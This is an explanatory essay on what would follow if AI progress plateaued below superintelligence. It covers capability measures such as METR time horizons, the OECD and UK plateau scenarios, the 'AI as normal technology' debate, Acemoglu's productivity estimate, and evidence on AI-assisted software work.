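# What Follows if AI Progress Stops Short of Superintelligence

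## What it means for AI to stop short of superintelligence

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The most capable AI systems have improved so fast since about 2012 that many developers, investors and governments now plan for the improvement to continue. But AI could stop improving, or nearly stop, while still well below superintelligence. People would then spend years working out what to do with systems of roughly constant ability.

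Nobody had observed such a halt by late 2026. That November, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, reported that model capabilities relevant to AI research and development were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). But the *International AI Safety Report*, written with guidance from over 100 experts, counts a slowdown or plateau before 2030 as plausible, alongside continued progress and dramatic acceleration (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

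Artificial general intelligence (AGI) lies between present systems and superintelligence. It usually means AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, rates AI on nine abilities from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. It defines AGI as scoring 5 on all nine, including handling objects and controlling robots. A system that could do any desk job but could not clear a table would therefore count as AGI under the usual definition but not under the paper's. The paper defines superintelligence as scoring above 5 on the seven abilities that are not physical.

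The upper boundary is blurred because a machine can surpass people in two ways. It can do things no human mind can do, or it can do ordinary intellectual work faster, more accurately and in more copies. The second kind of advantage already exists for some tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete successfully. Stopping at human level would therefore limit the quality of AI work, but not its speed or volume.

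A plateau is a period of years in which frontier AI improves little or not at all, whatever the cause. A ceiling is a limit that causes a plateau and that more money, computing power or effort of the same kind does not remove.

### Level, cause and duration

People who expect AI progress to plateau can expect very different worlds, because they may disagree about how capable AI will become first. The lowest candidate for the plateau is the level of present systems. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, has published a scenario of this sort, in which developers run into a "data wall", models still make basic reasoning errors, and AI settles into useful but narrow applications. The "Slow Burn" future in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* is similar.

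Progress could also continue for some years and stop just below AGI. Systems at that level might complete a month-long software project alone but still fail to learn new skills on the job as a new employee does. Hobbs and colleagues allow for such a late stop, noting that AI could advance rapidly through 2027 and only then plateau. Or AI could reach human level in all areas and stay there, matching skilled people without becoming much better than the best of them.

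Abilities also need not all stop improving at once. In one variant of the OECD paper's stall, coding and mathematics tools keep improving but general ability does not, because the training that works on checkable problems doesn't carry over to other kinds. Whether to call that a plateau is partly a matter of taste, and it would hardly feel like one to a programmer.

AI progress could stop for several reasons, all of which would produce the same flat line on a chart. The most obvious is a technical limit, where existing methods bring no further improvement however much anyone spends. Developers could also run short of an input such as electricity, chips or training data. Investors could withdraw, or governments and companies could choose to stop, out of caution or under public pressure. Only the technical limit is clearly a ceiling in the sense above. More spending can relieve a shortage of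 electricity, though building power stations takes years. Investors can also return, and a legislature can repeal a ban.

How long a pause lasts also depends largely on its cause. AI research has had "winters" before, when funding and results both dried up, and each ended when new methods arrived. A thirty-year pause, unlike a three-year one, would give firms, armies and laboratories time to reorganise around a fixed level of machine ability. In the third year, people would have trouble telling whether the pause was about to end or would last for decades.

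### How developers improve frontier models

A current AI model consists of a vast set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run huge amounts of text and other data through the model while an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the model slightly better at predicting the next word. Until about 2023, most progress came from doing this on a larger scale, with more parameters, data and computing power, or compute. According to figures collected by Hobbs and colleagues, the compute behind frontier models has more than quadrupled every year since 2010, and its cost rose 2.8-fold a year between 2015 and 2024.

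Developers were willing to pay because of scaling laws. A scaling law is a measured regularity that links a model's error to its size, its training data and its compute. In simplified form:

error = E + k × C^(−a)

Here C is compute, k and a are constants that researchers fit to past training runs, and E is the error that no amount of compute would remove. The exponent a is small. If it were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the removable part of the error by about 11%, and the next tenfold increase would cut what remained by another 11%. Under a law of this shape, more compute always reduces the error, but steady improvement requires multiplying the compute each time.

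Scaling laws describe error at predicting data, which is not the same as skill at useful work. Hobbs and colleagues stress that these laws are trends in past data and "not immutable rules", and they think larger models could keep getting better at prediction without getting much better at anything of economic value.

Since 2024, when OpenAI released its o1 models, developers have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning. They give the model problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code, and strengthen the patterns of step-by-step reasoning that lead to correct answers. The gains have been large but appear to generalise less well than those from pretraining, which is why essay-like or open-ended work has lagged.

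AI systems can also improve by using more compute when they answer a question. The model generates intermediate steps and checks them before answering, which takes more compute per answer. Bengio and colleagues credit this method with particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. Meanwhile, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed level of performance roughly every eight months from 2012 to 2023.

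A true plateau would require all of these methods to weaken at about the same time, with nothing new to replace them. When one method weakens and another takes over, as reinforcement learning partly did after 2024, the most capable models keep improving.

### How researchers measure the frontier

The measure that dominates the debate is METR's time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its staff collect tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, pay skilled people to do them, and record how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each. For every model METR fits a curve of this form:

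chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is always shorter. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, the 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon was about 26 minutes. According to the 2025 paper, the 50% horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

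The horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, though people often misread it as how long an AI system can work unattended. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that the system can do everything a person can do in two hours, because the tasks are self-contained, have clear criteria for success, and are timed by the pace of someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. A horizon is also an average over very uneven results. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

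The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures a broader range of abilities but is harder to interpret. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into a single score for general ability. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The units are arbitrary, and a single score can't be converted into hours or jobs. The index is useful for tracking trends. If progress plateaued, successive new models would have nearly the same score.

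### The OECD's stalled future

The most detailed published description of a plateau is "Progress Stalls," one of four scenarios for 2030 by Hobbs and colleagues. They give no probabilities. The experts they consulted mostly expected something between slower and continued progress, though some thought a stall was plausible.

In the scenario, progress flattens soon after 2025, and the best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025. Developers have made them easier to use and built them into more products, and adoption continues to spread. The systems handle short, clearly defined tasks well if a person writes detailed instructions, supplies the context and reviews the result. Their answers draw on broad knowledge but still include fabrications. Their memory is limited to stored notes. They fail to stay coherent over long tasks, work with robots only in tightly controlled settings or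 after extensive special training, and cannot smoothly join a conversation among several people. All scores on the nine-ability scale remain at their late-2024 levels of 2 or 3.

According to the paper, AI progress could stall if larger models and more reasoning training stop yielding gains, if compute or data run short, or if investment drops sharply. In this scenario, no innovation on the scale of the transformer (the 2017 design behind modern language models) restarts progress. Public caution or government policy could also cause a stall, intentionally or not. The paper makes a good counter-argument that a complete halt would require a lot to go wrong at once, since some useful algorithmic advances are likely in any five-year period and even disappointing returns from scale would probably bring small improvements.

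The authors make the scenario concrete by doubling the then-current 50% time horizon in each field once. In "Progress Slows", their next scenario up, horizons keep doubling, but each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before.

| Kind of task | 50% horizon in the 2025 data | Progress Stalls, 2030 | Progress Slows, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific questions | 741 minutes | 1 day | over 1 month |
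| Software engineering | 137 minutes | 4 hours | 2 days |
| Mathematics problems | 119 minutes | 3 hours | 17 days |
| Driving without intervention | 93 minutes | 3 hours | 10 hours |
| Web navigation | 2.5 minutes | 4 minutes | 1 hour |
| Computer use | 1.8 minutes | 3 minutes | 3 hours |
| Simulated robotics | 1.8 minutes | 3 minutes | 1 hour |

The figures seem to be rounded down, since twice 137 minutes is 4 hours 34 minutes but is given as "4 hours". The days are 24-hour days, not working days, so "2 days" of software work means at least 48 hours of a person's labour, or six ordinary working days. The inputs support this reading. If the doubling time starts at seven months and lengthens by 30% with each doubling, the horizon doubles between four and five times by mid-2030, growing from 137 minutes to about 57 hours. At an unchanged pace, it would double eight times and reach 24 days.

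The range within the stall column matters as much as the software figure, because a system that can do four hours of programming but only three minutes of clicking around an ordinary computer is a specialist's tool. The numbers outside software come from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which warns that the data for many of these benchmarks are less robust than those for its main software suite.

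Hobbs and colleagues compare the stall to the history of passenger aircraft. Speeds rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at around 500 knots, because drag climbs steeply near the speed of sound. They rightly call faster passenger flight "impractical". Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound for decades, but it never became the normal way to fly. A ceiling can therefore be a matter of cost. Flying at the old speed also kept getting cheaper and more common long after 1960.

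The "Progress Slows" scenario resembles the history of antibiotics. Researchers discovered new antibiotics rapidly from the 1940s to the 1960s, then more slowly once they had found those that existing methods could easily reach. In the AI version, systems in 2030 are clearly better than those of 2025. They can correct their own errors over tasks lasting hours or days and are useful assistants for computer errands. But they are still poor at learning new skills after release, and investors get less for their money with each round of spending.

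### Where a plateau would begin now

AI models exceeded the stall scenario's software figure almost immediately. Hobbs and colleagues published the paper on 3 February 2026, using information up to October 2025. On 20 February, METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart. The model's 50% horizon, as corrected in March, is 11 hours 59 minutes, more than two and a half times what the scenario allowed for 2030. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR did not give a more exact figure because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had then.

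The two sets of numbers are not strictly comparable. The OECD paper started from METR's 2025 estimates. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) then re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and some values changed. The March correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Results near the edge of the suite also depend heavily on a few tasks. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 drops to 7 hours 11 minutes on METR's private tasks alone, which is still well above 4 hours 34 minutes. There are deeper doubts about the measure itself. For example, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always raise difficulty by the same amount. None of these problems makes the stall figure for software an accurate description of the present frontier.

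A plateau that began at the end of 2026 would therefore start from a higher level than the one in the scenario. By the same rule, one more doubling from at least 16 hours gives at least 32 hours, or four working days. That is more than half of the roughly 57 hours that the "Progress Slows" rule gives for 2030.

AI is strongest in software, though, and METR's time horizons don't measure how far its other abilities have come. METR's November 2026 update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and models kept improving on work that a program can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If progress had stopped that month, the world would have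 had systems that could often do days of well-specified programming but could not be relied on to choose what was worth building.

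## The view that AI would become an ordinary technology

If frontier AI stopped improving short of superintelligence, firms and governments might take decades to absorb it, as they did with electricity and computers. People who hold this view still expect significant effects, but they think the pace would depend on how fast people rearrange their work, and that societies would have time to adjust.

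### Steam, electricity and computers

Earlier general-purpose technologies took a long time to raise productivity. According to an article published by the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam power raised productivity later and by less than scholars had believed, with the gains coming only after 1830. James Watt had patented his improved engine in 1769. Steam-powered industries were at first too small a share of the economy to raise overall productivity much, and owners had to gather workers into factories to get the full benefit.

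Factories were slow to benefit from electricity because their buildings were designed for steam. Digital Tonto's *it takes a lot more than a big idea* describes steam-age factories with several storeys arranged around one large engine, which turned a single shaft that drove all the belts at the same speed. Replacing the engine with a big electric motor and changing nothing else saved little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own small motor, because engineers could then lay out the floor in the order of the work. That often required a new building, and few owners would tear down a working factory just because electricity was available. Manufacturers were selling electric motors in the 1880s, but the big rise in American factory productivity came in the 1920s.

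Computers followed the same pattern. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, after firms had spent years reorganizing their administration around computers.

These cases are good evidence that there would be a lag, but poor evidence of how long it would last. Much of the forty years that electricity took was spent building power stations and wiring towns, whereas AI reaches people over existing networks and on devices they already own. The comparison does hold for the time spent rebuilding factories, because firms would also have to reorganize their work to use AI.

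### From invention to reorganised work

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not imply a small impact. They claim that people can keep control of AI as a tool, and that its transformative effects on the economy and society will take decades. They describe this as their median expectation and give no probabilities.

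*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Product development turns those methods into products. In early adoption, individuals and firms start using the products and learn how to benefit from them. Adaptation is the reorganisation of work, institutions and law. Narayanan's slides on the paper use software as an example. The language model is the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and adaptation would bring "extreme personalization", presumably meaning that people routinely have software made for their own needs.

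Each stage tends to be slower than the one before because it depends on more people. A single laboratory can train a new model in months. To turn it into a product, developers must find out what the model does reliably for real customers, and scores on standard tests are little help with that. Users then have to change their habits, which they do slowly but fairly predictably. Reorganisation is even slower and less predictable, because it often requires people with different interests to agree. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm caused by the delay.

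People may not use an AI capability even when it is available to them. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models such as o1 to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Developers would therefore have plenty of useful work to do during a plateau. But a better product can sometimes remove an obstacle to adoption quickly, which counts against the view that every obstacle will take decades to overcome.

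Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that weren't causing the delays. Earlier software has already produced many of the easy gains, and regulators or other outside constraints often limit the rest. In law and scientific research, they expect competition to cancel out much of the benefit. For example, if both sides in a lawsuit draft twice as many documents, each side also has twice as many to answer.

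Narayanan and Kapoor insist that AI's impact would be slow even if capabilities advanced rapidly, and they found it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 won them converts. A plateau would still strengthen their case. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, a repeating loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones. On a plateau, no such loop is producing large gains. People would also have to do most of the reorganising themselves, because redesigning a hospital or an insurer's claims department takes negotiation and open-ended judgement, which are among the things AI did worst in late 2026.

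A plateau could speed up adoption in one way and slow it in another. At present, people must keep deciding whether to adopt new abilities as developers release them, and a firm that redesigns a department around one year's models may find the design out of date by the next. If models stopped improving, firms could plan further ahead and regulators could write standards that lasted. But organisations holding out for more reliable systems might wait for years.

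The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035. But in a version posted on the online forum LessWrong, the blogger argues that gradual early effects don't show that AI is like past technologies. This objection is fair if AI keeps improving, but much weaker if AI plateaus, because any later surprise would have to come from wider or cleverer use of the same systems.

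### How far use has spread

By 2026 most Americans were using generative AI, but few used it heavily. In May 2026, 62% reported using it at work or at home, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* Nearly 90% of them used it every week but only a quarter used it every day, so daily users were about 15% of the population. Two surveys of use at work show it still rising towards 50%, while a third shows a fall.

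Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on the question asked. In the Stanford 2026 AI Index, 88% of organisations reported using AI in at least one business function during 2025, according to an October 2026 opinion piece in The National. The US Census Bureau reports a much lower share, partly because it surveys businesses of all sizes, most of which are small. The Bureau first asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services and later widened the question to any business function, so part of the rise in its figures comes from the change in wording.

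Senior executives in seven countries, surveyed between May and July 2026, expected AI to spread little further among firms. On balance, only 4% of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some within three years, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. In most of the countries, firms expected use of generative AI to fall and use of other kinds, such as robotics and machine learning for data processing, to rise. Counts of firms using AI don't measure how intensively each firm uses it, so they could stay flat while the economic effect grew.

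AI agents have spread least, although they are the form of AI most able to take over whole stretches of work. In the AI Index, their use was in single digits in almost every business function. *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed*, an August 2026 column in Business Standard, reports that 14% of workers in PwC's latest global workforce survey used generative AI daily and 6% used agents. The AI Index figures describe 2025, before the strongest current agents appeared, so they probably understate use at the end of 2026.

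The share of working hours that involve AI is a better guide than any of these counts, because it distinguishes someone who asks a chatbot one question a week from someone who works with it all day. Narayanan points out that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, cited in The National, put the share at 5.7% a year later. That is rapid growth, even from the top of the earlier range, but more than nine-tenths of working time still involved no generative AI.

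### Whether AI spreads faster than earlier technologies

The usual objection to the electricity comparison is that AI is already spreading much faster. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history, and notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers reached 20% in three. AI spreads quickly because it comes as a website or a new button in software people already use, so nobody has to buy a machine or rewire a building first. If this is right, people might absorb a fixed level of AI in ten years, rather than the forty that electricity took.

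Narayanan and Kapoor answer that access to a technology is only the start of its diffusion, or spread into actual use. They also think the comparisons are poor. Instagram isn't very useful until a person's friends join, and Netflix began with a limited catalogue and a subscription fee. Personal computers were expensive in the 1980s, so buying one was a bigger commitment than visiting a free website. Measured by hours of use, AI might have spread more slowly than the PC.

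Later user numbers weaken part of this reply. Narayanan and Kapoor say that ChatGPT's early growth soon flattened, taking a year to go from 100 million to 200 million users. But the UK government reports that weekly users then rose from roughly 200 million in mid-2024 to around 800 million by late 2025, so the early surge was more than curious people trying the product and leaving.

The rest of the reply is more convincing. The National notes that to get large gains from AI, a company has to connect models to its own data, fit them into existing systems, set up security and oversight, teach employees to delegate, and rethink roles and performance measures. It still has to do all this even if the software arrives overnight. The column concludes that if frontier development paused tomorrow, companies would still have an enormous backlog of valuable things to do with the AI they already had.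 Access to AI has clearly spread faster than access to earlier technologies did, but nobody has shown that companies are reorganising work any faster, and most of the gains from electricity came from reorganising work.

### Acemoglu's estimate of the gain

How much would this slow absorption be worth? The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He measures the gain in total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. His calculation rests on a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics, and needs only two inputs:

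productivity gain = share of output affected × average cost saving

If AI made tasks worth a tenth of all output 20% cheaper, the economy could produce the same things with 2% fewer resources and use the savings to produce more.

Acemoglu's share of output affected is about 4.6%. He starts from an estimate that AI could help with or take over about 20% of the work in the economy, and assumes that firms would find it worth using for 23% of that within ten years. His average cost saving is about 14.4%. Experiments suggested that AI cut labour costs by around 27% on the tasks it affected, and labour makes up a little over half of total costs. The result is:

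0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or about 0.7% over ten years

This is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. An earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gave a ceiling of 0.71%. Acemoglu thought even these figures might be too high, because the early experiments used tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. Much other work depends on context and has no agreed measure of success for an AI system to learn from.

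The calculation suits a plateau well because it holds AI's abilities fixed and estimates only how far firms would adopt them. But it fixes those abilities at roughly the level of 2023. AI has since become much more capable, so a plateau that began at the end of 2026 would need different inputs.

Acemoglu expected AI to affect 4.6% of output in a decade, which now looks too low. Generative AI already accounted for 5.7% of working hours in August 2025. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since using AI doesn't always lower the cost of an hour's work, but the share of hours would have to stop growing almost at once for the 4.6% estimate to be right. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also applies Acemoglu's framework to a wider range of occupations, with more of the work in each affected.

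The newer evidence on the cost saving is mixed, and studies of programmers alone range from large gains to a slowdown. The table therefore keeps Acemoglu's figure in the first three rows and doubles it in the last two. The rows below the first illustrate how much the inputs matter and are not forecasts.

| Assumption | Share of output affected | Average cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
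|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 0.07 points |
| Twice the share | 9.2% | 14.4% | 1.3% | 0.13 points |
| All the work he counts as exposed to AI | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.3 points |
| The same, with twice the saving | 20% | 28.8% | 5.8% | 0.6 points |
| Twice the exposed work, with twice the saving | 40% | 28.8% | 11.5% | 1.1 points |

American labour productivity grew roughly one percentage point a year faster for about a decade after the mid-1990s, and economists credit computers with a good part of that. The comparison with AI is rough, because labour productivity also rises when firms buy more equipment. Still, something like the bottom row would have to hold for AI to have an effect of that size within ten years. The middle rows seem a more reasonable guide to the first decade of a plateau, and the share affected could keep rising for decades afterwards.

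The formula omits some effects of AI, and raising its inputs doesn't correct for them. *contra acemoglu on ai*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that it leaves out AI's effect on research and development. A one-off saving on existing tasks raises the level of output once, but faster research could raise the growth rate year after year. The essay suggests that even fairly mild changes in how research works could double productivity growth. This is the most serious objection to the low estimate. A plateau in AI progress would weaken the objection, but it would still apply because scientists could find new uses for AI systems that had stopped improving.

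### The UK government's "Slow Burn" scenario

The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes what this kind of future might look like day to day. In its "Slow Burn" scenario, AI progress slows after 2028 because of limits in compute, specialised data and current model designs. Slow Burn has the lowest capability score of the report's five scenarios, but its AI systems are still substantially more capable than those of 2026. The government does not estimate how likely the scenario is.

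By 2030 in this scenario, AI writes nearly all code and beats experts at software engineering, cybersecurity and other work whose results a program can check. It helps discover new drugs and materials. It handles well-defined errands as well as a competent human assistant and can learn on the job at a basic level. But it does not retain those skills well, produces few novel insights, and still needs a person to step in occasionally. Skilled people remain better at strategy, setting goals, negotiating, building relationships and making sensitive judgements. Robots can do precise, repetitive work in factories and similar controlled settings.

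People use these systems widely but give them limited access and autonomy, because they worry about reliability and liability for mistakes, and because many organisations are slow to change. Use is heaviest in well-resourced firms in finance, technology, professional services and the life sciences. Populist parties campaign against AI, which deters some organisations from using it in healthcare, education and criminal justice. The boost to economic growth is minimal.

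Job losses are mostly confined to junior roles and to jobs that consist of carrying out instructions, and some employers simply hire fewer people. Software engineering, customer service and accountancy suffer most. Those who lose their jobs often accept much lower pay elsewhere, and few new occupations emerge to absorb them. Many office workers who keep their jobs spend the day managing several AI agents, checking on them periodically, and put more of their own effort into framing problems and validating results.

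The outlook to 2040 depends on whether organisations overcome the obstacles to adoption. If they do, growth would rise and job losses might too. Otherwise, in this scenario, AI would leave a modest economic legacy, like that of information and communication technology in the 1990s. That comparison is rather generous judging by the American record, since it would put AI near the bottom row of the table above.

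In this scenario, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms security experts but adds almost nothing to growth, which is hard to believe. The scenario gets this result by giving both capability and adoption the lowest score. Its companion, "Open Frontier", has the same capability score but assumes that cheap open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can run and alter, become nearly as good as the best proprietary ones. Businesses then adopt AI much more widely, with modest economic gains and considerable job losses. A plateau in capability would therefore not make AI an ordinary technology unless adoption also stayed difficult.

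## The view that existing systems would still transform work

Many people who expect AI to change work a great deal think the change no longer depends on better models. They think firms use only a fraction of what existing systems can do, so work would keep changing for years after models stopped improving. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that much of this ability goes unused, and attribute this to how slowly firms and professions reorganise. The rival explanation is that hardly anyone has paid to train the models for particular jobs, which more spending could fix much faster than it could reorganise an institution such as a hospital.

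### The argument between Douglas and Patel

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in May 2025 that existing algorithms could automate white-collar work even if algorithms never improved again, provided developers had enough of the right kinds of data. On the same episode, his colleague Trenton Bricken said he expected this to happen within five years, even if developers had to spoon-feed the model every task.

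Their argument rests partly on how training works and partly on money. Reinforcement learning needs a task at which the model sometimes succeeds and a way to tell when it has succeeded. Programming usually offers both, but a lot of office work doesn't. Douglas would start by training models on recordings of people at work, in the extreme case recording every screen in America, to give them a rough idea of how each job is done. Developers could then set long tasks whose results are easy to judge, such as building a website that works and that people like.

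Preparing all this would be expensive, but a developer would pay for it once and could then run any number of copies of the trained model. Suppose 100,000 people do a job for $60,000 a year each. Together they earn $6 billion a year, so a $100 million training programme would cost less than a week of their pay. The return would be lower for small occupations and for the parts of a job that differ between employers.

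Investors have backed the idea by funding Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *You Better Mechanize* quotes the company's estimate that American workers earn a combined total of around $18 trillion a year. Douglas and Patel both invested in Mechanize, so their disagreement doesn't come from opposing financial interests.

Douglas worried that office workers could lose their jobs a decade before robots and automated biology made anyone much better off. Robots lag behind because there is no collection of recorded human movement comparable to the code on the internet. Patel thought the average person might fare better, since cheap machine thinking would make physical work more valuable.

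Patel (2025) replied to the main claim the following month. He wrote that if progress stopped then, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to do chores for his podcast, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated them five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and working out what he and the audience liked, whereas a model, he argued, stays at the level of skill it starts with. He compared instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one a longer set of written instructions. Models pick up his style after he has rewritten a few of their paragraphs, but they lose it when the session ends.

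Patel's figure is surprisingly high for a sceptic. It is only an upper limit, but if even a fifth of white-collar jobs disappeared, the loss would be far worse than in an ordinary recession. The figure also refers to the models of June 2025, which were much weaker than those of late 2026.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed that mass automation of office work was unlikely without further progress. But in a comment on Patel's essay, he argued that a little extra training on examples would probably fix the podcast chores, and that nobody had yet turned this into an easy-to-use product. He also thought that models failed at most useful tasks for other reasons. In software, for instance, they couldn't yet match what a person could do in three hours. The best models' time horizons are now several times longer, so failure to learn on the job probably explains more of what still goes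 wrong than it did in 2025.

By the end of that year, developers were buying practice environments in which models learned to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel (2025) argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that this training was pointless if models would soon learn on the job, and that AGI was not imminent if they wouldn't. In a plateau, models would still be unable to learn on the job, so developers would have to rely on training them in advance. How much office work this training could cover would depend on how much of that work uses skills thousands of people share, and how much requires knowledge of a particular firm and its customers. Neither Douglas nor Patel measures these proportions.

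### Getting more out of the same model

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz points out that employers train people for years before some of them become profitable. Few firms invest that much in an AI system. They would have more reason to do so during a plateau, and they could copy whatever worked elsewhere.

The simplest gain would come from lower prices. If better algorithms kept halving the compute needed for a given result every eight months, as they did until 2023, the same work would need an eighth of the compute after two years. A firm could then afford to run a task several times and keep the best result. Four independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would produce at least one success 94% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, though, and running GPT-5 again would not have helped with the METR tasks it failed every time.

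A firm could also pay to have a model trained for one job. According to Mowshowitz, the model wouldn't need to be good at anything else, as long as it passed unfamiliar cases to a supervisor, as a junior employee should.

Software around the model can make up for some of its weaknesses. It can supply the firm's documents and past examples, keep notes between sessions, and divide a job among several copies of the model with different instructions. Patel complained that a coding agent would undo an improvement they had made together because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change. Mowshowitz suggested putting the reason in a code comment, as human programmers do, but he did not know whether this would work.

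Small improvements in the reliability of each step make a system much more likely to finish a long job without error. If a job has 20 steps and the system gets each one right 95% of the time, it will do so only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will do so 82% of the time. A firm can get some of that improvement by adding automatic checks, without changing the model. Patel and Mowshowitz disagree about tax returns because Patel sees a long project that nobody can judge until the end, while Mowshowitz sees a series of short tasks, most of which are easy to check.

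Some of these gains would show up in the measures people use to detect a plateau. Specialised training raises scores on any benchmark that resembles the job. Better tools and automatic checks can lengthen time horizons, because METR tests models together with software that lets them act. Lower prices raise scores if testers respond by allowing more attempts or longer reasoning. Measured performance could therefore rise slowly for years after the underlying models had stopped improving.

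Redesigning work around AI would raise output even if the systems' test scores stayed the same. A firm can give the machine whole batches of the tasks it does well and move people to the points where it tends to fail. It can also exploit the differences between software and staff. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* notes that AI systems don't tire, and that a team of them held up by its one expert could copy that expert. The essay estimates that such advantages might make AI several times more productive than people of equal intelligence, but it adds that a customer support agent can't talk faster than the customer. It assumes AI that has roughly reached human level, so these gains would be largest if progress plateaued late.

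### Whether faster coding becomes more software

Software is the best place to test these claims, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within twelve months by using AI. He would measure output by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues normally review before merging.

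*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. The pull requests also got larger, which suggests developers weren't just splitting up their work to look more productive. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

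Not all of the doubling was due to AI. The researchers estimated a gain of about 46% by comparing each developer's output with their own earlier output and with that of colleagues in the same month. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. The researchers think those methods understate an effect that grows over time.

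The growth over time matters most for a plateau. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the remaining gain came with continued use. This is consistent with people getting more out of the same tools as they learn to work with them. But three new frontier models came out during the study, and the researchers could not separate the effects of better models from those of growing experience.

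The gain was about 44% in code collections created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the smaller gain could have been chance. Newer code also uses more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. Still, the pattern resembles that of electric motors, which helped most in factories designed around them.

The company had unusually favourable conditions, including no limit on spending. Its monthly bill for the main coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests. Coarse measures of quality, such as the share of changes that developers later reversed, did not get worse. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, likewise found that most pull requests written by people with AI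 help closed without any explicit review.

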